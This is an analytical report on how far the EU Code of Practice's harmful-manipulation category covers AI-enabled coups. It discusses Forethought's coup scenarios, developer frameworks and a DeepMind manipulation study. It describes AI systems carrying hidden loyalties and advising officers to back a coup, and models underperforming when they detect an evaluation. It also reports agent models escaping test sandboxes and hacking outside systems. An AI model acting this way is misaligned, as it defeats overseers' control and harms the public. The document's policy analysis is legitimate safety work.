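# How much of the risk of AI-enabled coups the EU Code's harmful-manipulation category covers

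## What does the EU Code ask of AI developers, and what is an AI-enabled coup?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" in this report) covers the most advanced models and very large-scale harm. Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which concerns AI that distorts what people believe or do. It is the only one of the four whose description mentions democratic processes.

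In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group relies on advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. The Code's four risks don't explicitly include such coups. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since people who seize power usually have to deceive or win over many others. But they also need force, planning and obedience, and it is far from clear that a rule about manipulation covers those.

### The AI Act and the Code

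The Code rests on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 of the Act puts extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report that draws on the Commission's guidance, lists these duties. Providers must evaluate their models, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must assess and reduce the risks, document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

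Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and an appendix to the Code restates the definition. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model and pass it on. The text is easiest to consult in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

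The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who chaired the Code's drafting wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced ones.

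Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act is legally binding. The official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), presents the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but adds that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow every step in the Code and still be in breach of the Act.

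### The four listed risks and the duties attached to them

Appendix 1.4 of the Code calls the four "specified systemic risks":

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
- Loss of control: humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
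- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, at scale or among high-stakes decision-makers.

All four go through the same procedure, which a signatory must complete at least once before it puts a model on the EU market. Being on the list matters most at the first step, identification. For any other risk, the signatory compiles candidates from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), considers their nature and sources, and decides for itself which are systemic and stem from its model. The remaining duties don't apply to the candidates it rules out. Under Measure 2.1, however, the signatory must identify the four listed risks for every covered model, so a company that thinks concerns about AI manipulation are overblown must still do the work and show it to the regulator. "Concentration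 of power" is only an example for the open search, so it matters whether a coup fits under one of the four listed risks.

The signatory then writes risk scenarios, which describe how the risk could turn into real harm. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, but lets the company choose what they depict. For example, the company could write several scenarios about election bots and none in which a president's staff use the model to mislead a constitutional court.

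The company then analyses the risk. It gathers background information from literature, incident records and expert interviews, and runs evaluations (tests of what the model can do and tends to do) that are at least state of the art. Some of this testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The company also builds on its scenarios to model the risk, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The Code accepts a qualitative score for this estimate, such as "moderate". After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and must normally give independent outside evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

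The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each listed risk, it must define tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must justify why a model at a given tier is acceptable and leave a safety margin, for instance because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do. For an unlisted risk, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Manipulation is a listed risk, so the company must define measurable tiers for it, though it sets those tiers itself.

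A company that finds a risk unacceptable has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, and put safeguards in place before repeating the assessment. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Separate security commitments address theft of the model and unauthorised access to it, by insiders as well as outsiders.

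Finally the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The report must justify the decision to proceed, give the evaluation results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models the company generally updates the report at least every six months. Serious incidents have shorter deadlines for a first report:

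| If the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company may examine some listed risks more closely than others. Samwald and colleagues write in a recital that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so a signatory may assess manipulation, judge the danger low and spend most of its effort on biological risks. The duty also covers manipulation only as the Code defines it, so even a very diligent assessment can miss a way of seizing power that falls outside that definition.

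### Signatories, and enforcement since August 2026

Arab48 reports that the Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to sign the Code of Practice or to comply with all three of its chapters in another way.

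The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; Stan (2026) gives the same two figures in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period.

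The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

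Pressure on the Commission had grown over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during tests when it should have had no real internet access. The Commission sent both companies two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers, and it had imposed no sanction by then.

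The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, while Article 55 requires providers to address risks from developing their models, as KultureGeek explains. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers contest the Act's reach. A broad reading of the exemption would weaken the Commission's authority over models that a company uses only in-house, where some of the most worrying coup scenarios start.

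Publicly known enforcement has so far concerned hacking, security and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, has said that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. It is unclear how strictly the Commission would interpret the duty to assess manipulation.

### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

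In a coup, military or other elites seize state power by force or the threat of force. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. Coups have become less common in recent decades.

In a self-coup, a sitting president or prime minister takes powers that the law does not give them, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he shut down Congress. Forethought calls this an "executive coup".

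Democratic backsliding is slower. A head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on their own power, and each step may be lawful or at least arguable. In extreme cases backsliding ends in a self-coup, but it can be hard to say when it became one. This makes backsliding hard to write rules against. Honest politicians also ask AI systems for much of the help a backsliding leader would want, such as drafting campaign messages, finding legal arguments or planning a lobbying effort.

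### The argument that AI makes coups easier

Seizing and keeping power has always taken many people. Soldiers and officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. Coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's central claim is that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, because someone who controls machines that can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would not have to persuade people to do it.

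The claim concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. In April 2025 the three researchers wrote that such AI was much more advanced than anything then available, and that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They see part of the danger in the number of copies that could run at once. If AI systems became as efficient as the human brain in their use of computation, by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies, which would work around the clock and think much faster than people. That extrapolation rests on a big assumption about efficiency, though the argument would still hold with far fewer copies.

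They name three conditions that would raise the risk:

- Singular loyalty: the leaders of an army, government or company replace people with AI systems that openly obey them alone.
- Secret loyalty: an AI system appears to serve an institution while it covertly works for one person or group.
- Exclusive access: a few people can use AI that is far more capable than anything available to those who might stop them.

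These conditions reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive whose AI researchers obey every instruction could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models.

Forethought regards six capabilities as critical for seizing control: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. A leader could use persuasion to win elections by large margins, or to spread disinformation aimed at particular groups. But the researchers would generally share persuasion, strategy and forecasting abilities with the public, because they see the danger in one person having them alone. The Code instead focuses on how well a model can manipulate, and a test of that gives the same result whether everyone has the model or only a president does.

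On this account, the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies. Yet the Code relies on those same companies to write the scenarios, set the tiers and judge the results, with outside evaluators and the AI Office as a check.

The three researchers raise the objection that no army would hand its weapons to machines that obey one person, and they grant much of it. Armed forces vet what they buy and care a great deal about the chain of command, and there would be strong public pressure for military AI to follow the law. But the researchers argue that rivalry between states will push armies to automate anyway, and that a war or a crisis will cut testing short. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief also has a respectable reason to ask that the systems follow his or her orders. And a plotter wouldn't need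 the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

This is a strong argument against the claim that such a coup could not happen, but a much weaker reason to think one likely, because it rests on illustrative scenarios and on abilities that AI did not have when it was written. That gap has since narrowed somewhat. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence of real offensive cyber skill, though breaking into a software platform falls far short of taking over an army's drones. The point about battalions also needs a qualification. A small force wins only if the others stay in barracks, and they often stay there because they believe the coup has already succeeded. Forethought describes how AI could help to create that belief. Plotters could hack military communications, or take control of an AI adviser that officers have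 come to rely on and have every copy recommend support for the coup.

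## What does the Code mean by harmful manipulation?

An AI adviser that talks officers into backing a coup manipulates them in the everyday sense. Whether the Code's harmful-manipulation category covers this case depends on three sentences in point 4 of Appendix 1.4.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". The distortion has to work "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The category includes "significantly enhancing capabilities" for persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in conversations that run over several turns and where people are unaware of the influence or couldn't reasonably detect it. The Code says such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including by exploiting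 people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

### The four conditions

The opening sentence contains four conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

| Condition | An example that meets it | An example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic distortion | A party uses a model to tell a rival's voters that the election is on a different day | A model gives millions of people the wrong election date by mistake |
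| Of human behaviour or beliefs | A forged intelligence report convinces ministers that an attack is coming | False figures lead an automated trading program to sell its shares |
| In a large population or high-stakes decision-makers | A government uses a model to deceive the judges of a constitutional court | A fraudster uses a model to win one pensioner's trust and savings |
| By persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | A model writes each member of parliament a different misleading message, built around that member's private worries | A general uses a model to find the judges' homes, then locks the judges up until they rule his way |

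The Code defines neither "strategic" nor "distortion". "Strategic" presumably means that someone, or the model itself, is pursuing an aim, which rules out honest mistakes. "Distortion" is harder to interpret because the Code lists persuasion as a means without requiring it to be false or underhand, and an accurate, open argument can change millions of minds. If all effective persuasion counted as distortion, the category would include an ordinary campaign speech written with AI, so the word must exclude something. A sensible reading is that people end up believing or doing what they wouldn't have if they had been able to judge the matter fairly. But the Code contains no such test, so each company has to draw the line itself, although signatories have discussed in a Commission taskforce how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk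 forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The Code's definition covers distortion of either behaviour or belief. For example, a message that frightens voters into staying at home distorts their behaviour even if it doesn't change their opinion of the candidates. The target must be a person, however, and institutions that hand decisions to software have fewer people to manipulate.

The category covers manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as "large populations", so it includes a plotter who deceives a handful of judges or senior officers. With "large populations" alone, it would cover little beyond mass campaigns such as election disinformation. Deceiving five judges can still be a systemic risk because the AI Act's definition concerns the scale of the impact, and a ruling that lets a president ignore parliament affects a whole country. The Code also names these decision-makers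 in the listed risk itself, so a company can't exclude them for being few.

It is unclear how senior someone must be to count as a high-stakes decision-maker. A chief of the defence staff surely qualifies. A battalion commander probably does on the day of a coup, when the outcome may depend on whether the battalion moves, but would be hard to describe that way on most other days. An ordinary soldier almost certainly doesn't qualify alone. Thousands of soldiers might count as a large population, but the Code sets no minimum size.

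The Code's definition doesn't list force or bribery as means of manipulation. Blackmail is a borderline case, and a company could defend either counting it or leaving it out. A threat isn't persuasion in the narrow sense of winning someone over by argument. But a threat that a model has pieced together from a judge's private messages is certainly personalised, and the definition doesn't limit "targeting" to advertising or political messages.

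### What "enabling" adds

Because of the word "enabling", the category covers what people do with a model as well as what the model does unprompted. A model that never misleads anyone by itself could still pose this risk by giving a campaign team the means to mislead millions. The CBRN and cyber-offence entries also work this way, but they mention "malicious actors" and the manipulation entry doesn't. A company therefore can't dismiss a scenario just because the user is an elected government or a respectable business. That matters for coups, since Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt one.

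The category seems to include cases where a model manipulates people of its own accord, although "enabling" fits them a little awkwardly because the model itself does the manipulating. Appendix 1.3 lists a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully as a possible source of systemic risk, and gives manipulation and deception as examples. It would be odd to treat that tendency as a source of risk but exclude the manipulation that results from it.

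"Significantly enhancing" suggests a comparison with what the user could do without the model. A model adds little if it writes slightly better leaflets than a party's own staff, but a great deal if it lets five people hold a million tailored conversations. The Code gives no baseline, so a company could compare its model with unaided humans or with AI tools already on the market. Comparing it with existing tools would make almost any new model look less dangerous.

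The word "particularly" in the Code gives priority to long conversations and hidden influence but doesn't exclude other cases. A forged recording played once, just before a vote, can meet all four conditions, and so can a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI and then lies.

### The glossary on "deception" and "including"

Of the terms that set the category's limits, the glossary defines only deception, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition doesn't require deciding whether a model can intend to deceive. "Systematically" excludes isolated errors, but a recurring error could still count as deception, such as the wrong election date in the table. That example falls outside the category only because nobody is pursuing an aim.

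The definition refers to the behaviour of models, which raises the question of whether it covers people who use a model to deceive. Suppose a plotter asks a model for a false news report and then publishes it. The model has not deceived the plotter, but its output produces false beliefs in readers, and "others" is broad enough to include them. A narrower reading would make little sense, since the category is about enabling manipulation.

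Deception also includes behaviour that serves a goal by "evading oversight". The drafters' example is a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. This part of the definition is most useful for the loss-of-control risk, whose description also mentions deception, and has a limited effect on manipulation. A model that hides its persuasive skill from testers is deceptive in the Code's sense, but that deception is harmful manipulation only if it also meets the other conditions, including the one about targets. The executives who decide on a release are arguably high-stakes decision-makers, but it would be hard to argue that the engineers who run the tests are.

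The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a "non-exhaustive set" that is also the minimum, and the definition extends to grammatical variations such as "includes". Because the category "includes" significantly enhanced capabilities, a company must assess at least those but can't assume they are the whole category. It might also have to assess, for example, a model that is no more persuasive than its predecessor but so much cheaper that far more groups could afford a manipulation campaign.

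The four conditions aren't loosened in this way, because they are in the opening sentence, which doesn't use "including". The targets and the means are closed lists. An argument that the category also covers force, or machines that simply obey, would therefore need support from outside this glossary entry, such as the recital that calls for the Code to be read in light of its purpose.

### What the mention of democratic processes does

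The definition mentions democratic processes as something that "Such capabilities", meaning the capabilities for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, could damage. That damage is neither a further condition for the category nor a separate way into it, so the category doesn't cover threats to democracy as such. It applies if someone uses a model to mislead central bankers and profit from their decisions, even though no election or parliament is harmed. It doesn't apply to soldiers closing a parliament by force, though it might apply to the lies that brought them there.

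The European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the reference but found it too vague. Its *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) recommends that the Code name concrete threats, including synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting, invented news about candidates and forged election records. It also proposes a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", as in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Most of the election threats on its list involve deceiving a large population, so they would generally meet the four conditions already. Naming them would mainly make them harder for a company to overlook. The list also includes opaque use of AI by governments, which would often fall outside the present category because it doesn't have to involve manipulating anyone.

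The organisation suggests placing the hacking of voter databases under cyber offence, which fits the narrow reading of manipulation. However, it wrongly says that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.1 also lists democratic processes and concentration of power as examples for the open search.

### How the wording changed over three drafts

The European Commission published a first draft of the Code of Practice in November 2024. The second followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Each draft listed the risks that every company with a covered model would have to address, and the list became shorter.

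| Version | Name of the category | Other risks on the compulsory list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research and development; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination |
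| Third draft, March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control |
| Final text, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control |

The first version was broad, covering large-scale disinformation and misinformation as well as manipulation. Its examples were election interference, loss of trust in the media, and knowledge becoming uniform or oversimplified. Some of these can happen without a manipulator. If millions of people get the same bland summary of a political dispute from the same chatbot, their knowledge becomes more uniform without anyone planning it.

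The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) dropped misinformation, trust in the media and uniform knowledge. It kept "large-scale election interference" and added coordinated manipulation campaigns that harmfully distort public debate, knowledge and behaviour. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* predicted that the election example would be difficult to apply because it left companies so much room to decide whether interference had met the threshold.

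The final text omits the election example, which leaves companies even more room for interpretation. An AI-run campaign that deceives voters still meets the four conditions. But someone arguing that the category also covers other kinds of election interference, such as tampering with the count, can no longer cite that example.

Two other differences between the December and July versions made the category wider. In December, the manipulation had to pose "risks to fundamental rights or democratic values", whereas the final July text mentions democracy only as something that manipulation might damage. The December version also required manipulation to be large-scale, which would have made it hard to include the deception of a few judges. For coups, the addition of high-stakes decision-makers probably matters more than the loss of the election example, since coup plotters can often succeed by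 misleading a few well-placed people.

The shorter compulsory list drew criticism from two sides. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four remaining risks and feared that having to assess all four would shut out smaller developers and researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the compulsory list included neither discrimination nor harm to privacy. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), civil-society groups complained that fundamental rights now appeared only "on an informational basis". The drafters did not put discrimination back, so harmful manipulation is the only listed risk in the final text whose description mentions fundamental rights.

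No version of the Code put concentration of power on the compulsory list. The first two drafts also left it out of the optional risks, though these included threats to democratic processes, public security and human agency. It first appeared after the second draft, as an example for the open search.

The second draft sets out how the drafters chose the listed risks, which may explain why coups were left out. Some of their considerations would favour including coups, such as whether harm is hard to reverse and whether small groups can have an outsized effect. But for practical reasons, the drafters also wanted risks that major international frameworks already recognised and that model developers could assess, and they looked for existing work showing that such assessment was possible. Coups would have done badly on those practical grounds in December 2024, four months before Forethought published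 its study. This explanation is a guess, because the draft's note on the list doesn't discuss concentration of power.

### The AI Act's own ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act also bans certain manipulative practices. The ban applies to individual AI systems, meaning finished products such as an app, and depends on significant harm to people. The Code covers the underlying model and what it might enable.

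The European Partnership for Democracy says that the ban, or the related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, arguably covers analysing voter data to target individuals with political messages. But it calls the requirements very strict, because someone would have to show significant harm and a direct causal link between the system and that harm. It adds that the Commission's guidelines on the bans do little to clarify either point.

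Suppose a company builds an app on a general-purpose model, and a government uses the app to send misleading messages to constitutional judges. To apply the ban in Article 5(1)(a), the authorities would have to connect the app to a significant harm, which is difficult when a court ruling has many causes and the damage falls on the public. Under the Code, the model's developer has to assess in advance whether its model enables such manipulation. The developer may still conclude that the risk is acceptable and release the model, whereas an app that meets the conditions of the ban is illegal.

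## What do developers test for under this heading?

Developers have to turn the Code's definition of harmful manipulation into tests with a measurable result. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does this by having people chat with a model and checking whether they change their minds. This covers an important part of the category, but a model that changes few minds in such a test can still be very useful to someone who wants to seize power.

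### The scenarios that signatories discussed

Companies that have signed the Code meet the Commission in a Signatory Taskforce. At the third meeting, on 27 March 2026, they discussed how to write realistic manipulation scenarios. CADE lists chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as possible settings. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* lists chatbots, third-party applications and agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. Both accounts sort scenarios by how a person comes into contact with the model.

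| Contact with the model | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | A voter asks about a referendum and the chatbot steers her towards one side |
| Third-party application | A news app built on the model gives each reader a slanted summary |
| Agent | An AI agent runs hundreds of false accounts that argue with voters |
| Disseminated content | A campaign posts forged recordings of a rival |

Sorting by kind of contact is useful to testers because each kind needs a different experiment. A company can test a chatbot by letting volunteers talk to it, but to test forged recordings it needs people who watch or listen to them and never talk to the model.

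The sorting leaves out who is manipulating whom, and why. A shop and a president's office could install the same chatbot, one to advise customers and the other to advise ministers, and both would count as chatbot scenarios. The Code specifically includes high-stakes decision-makers, yet neither account mentions them. (Both accounts are short, so the participants may well have discussed targets too.)

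The sorting also assumes that the victim comes into contact with the model or its output. Suppose a general asks a model which roads to block and which barracks to surround. He is the only person in contact with the model, and nobody is manipulating him. The assumption is fair in a discussion about manipulation, but a company that bases its scenarios on it is unlikely to come across the parts of a coup that don't involve changing anyone's mind.

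Digital Watch also reports a proposal that each company estimate when its future models might exceed the highest risk tier that any of its existing models has reached. If a company defines its manipulation tiers by how well a model persuades, its forecast will cover only persuasion.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model may pose severe risk without mitigations. It has one such level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially, because research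 on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

| | The Code | Google's level |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Distorted behaviour or beliefs | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour |
| People affected | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | People in the high-stakes contexts that Google has identified |
| Means | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Manipulation during interactions with the model |
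| Manipulator | A user or, it seems, the model itself | A person who misuses the model |
| Point of comparison | None | A world without generative AI |

Google's level is narrower than the Code's text, mainly because its wording refers to interactions with the model. King (2026), in the Google DeepMind blog post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the level as covering "direct human-AI interactions". A forged intelligence report that a minister reads on paper can meet all four of the Code's conditions. But on an ordinary reading of Google's wording, the forgery wouldn't count towards its threshold, because the minister never interacts with the model.

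Google is stricter than the Code about what a model is compared with. The Code doesn't specify a baseline, but Google compares its model with a world that has no generative AI, so a model can't stay below the threshold just because competitors' models are equally manipulative.

When Google later decides whether its safeguards are good enough, however, it may consider that another public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. The AI Office seems wary of this kind of reasoning. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office discussed clauses that let a company advance its models' capabilities because competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. It said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

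For a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which aims to protect the model against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers. Google says it doesn't recommend more because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons are plausible for an election campaign, in which journalists and opponents have months to expose a lie, but they are much weaker for a coup. A false order sent to a dozen officers at night only has to be believed until morning, and the public can't correct it because they haven't seen it.

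For manipulation and the other misuse risks, the framework also requires safeguards on use only before external release, not when a company uses its own model internally. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insider misuse for now. Those measures may be enough for an ordinary employee, but Forethought's list of likely plotters includes the leaders of top AI companies, who could change the access rules themselves.

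### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the main dangers in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address the subject through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. This weakened the checks before release, because a model that crosses a capability threshold in a tracked category needs safeguards before the company can release it. A ban on political campaigning mostly matters once customers are using the model, and it only works if the company notices when someone breaks it.

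Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's list in the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which the consultancy site Tech Jacks Solutions dates to 28 May 2026. OpenAI says the framework builds on its Preparedness Framework and explains how its practices align with the Code. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it sets capability tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. Tech Jacks Solutions treats the manipulation category as OpenAI's own idea, but it is the fourth risk listed in the Code. The Code is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI brought it back, which suggests that the compulsory list can make a company assess a risk it had chosen to stop tracking.

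It is less clear how much OpenAI will assess under that heading. Blockport reports that an OpenAI document defines systemic risk as a foreseeable possibility of more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Those figures also appear in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the document addresses too. If the report is accurate and OpenAI applies the figures to manipulation, its definition is far narrower than the EU's, which also counts harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A president may trick a constitutional court into cancelling an election without killing anyone or damaging any property. Democratic backsliding would also be hard to describe as a single incident, because it is a long series of steps.

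Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, while preparing for the Californian law. The announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control as risks the framework covered, but didn't mention manipulation. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, which predates the final Code, tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and had no threshold for manipulation. Both companies have signed the Code, so they must give the AI Office measurable tiers for manipulation. They may have set these in documents that only the AI Office has seen.

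### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. The 10,101 participants, recruited through crowd-working websites, lived in the United States (3,749), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762).

In the policy studies, each participant first rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size:

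- One group chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- Another group chatted with the model when it had the same kind of hidden goal, but instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive them.
- A control group read a set of cards, which looked like summaries of opinions from the top Google Search results.

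The chats lasted at least five exchanges. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compares chatting to reading one-sided information, not to reading balanced information or none.

Afterwards, participants rated the policy again. The researchers invited them to sign a petition and to donate some of their bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. The group didn't exist, but participants learned this only at the end, so when they decided whether to donate, they believed it would cost them money.

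The other studies followed the same pattern. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to see a financial adviser and whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two fictitious food supplements and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. A belief was "strengthened" if the participant began on the side the model or cards argued for, or exactly in the middle, and moved further towards that side. It was "flipped" if the participant began on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint.

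They reported results as odds ratios. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of card readers and 40% of chatters flip. The odds are 30 to 70 for the readers and 40 to 60 for the chatters, so the odds ratio is about 1.56. A ratio of 1 would mean that chatting made no difference.

The table shows where the researchers found statistically significant differences, with the three countries combined.

| Subject | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or adviser | Money |
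|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chat groups above cards | Both chat groups above cards | Both chat groups above cards | None |
| Finance | Both chat groups above cards, and highest with manipulative instructions | Both chat groups above cards | None | Both chat groups above cards |
| Health | Chat without manipulative instructions below cards | Chat with manipulative instructions above both other groups | None | None |

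The model often did better than the cards, but in health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference.

A second AI system searched the model's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet on policy, the two versions had no detectably different effect on people's views or their willingness to sign. The manipulative techniques seem to have added little to the conversations' persuasiveness.

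So the study's main measure can also be broader than the Code's category. It records a change of mind whether the cause was an honest argument or a trick, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". A model that persuaded people with accurate facts alone could score highly, even though this wouldn't be "distortion" in any sensible reading of the Code.

The study is good evidence that a chatbot can shift ordinary people's opinions more than one-sided reading can, at least immediately after the conversation. The researchers point out that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society. That argument fits the Code's "large populations" well but not high-stakes decision-makers, because small shifts in a few judges' opinions may not change a ruling.

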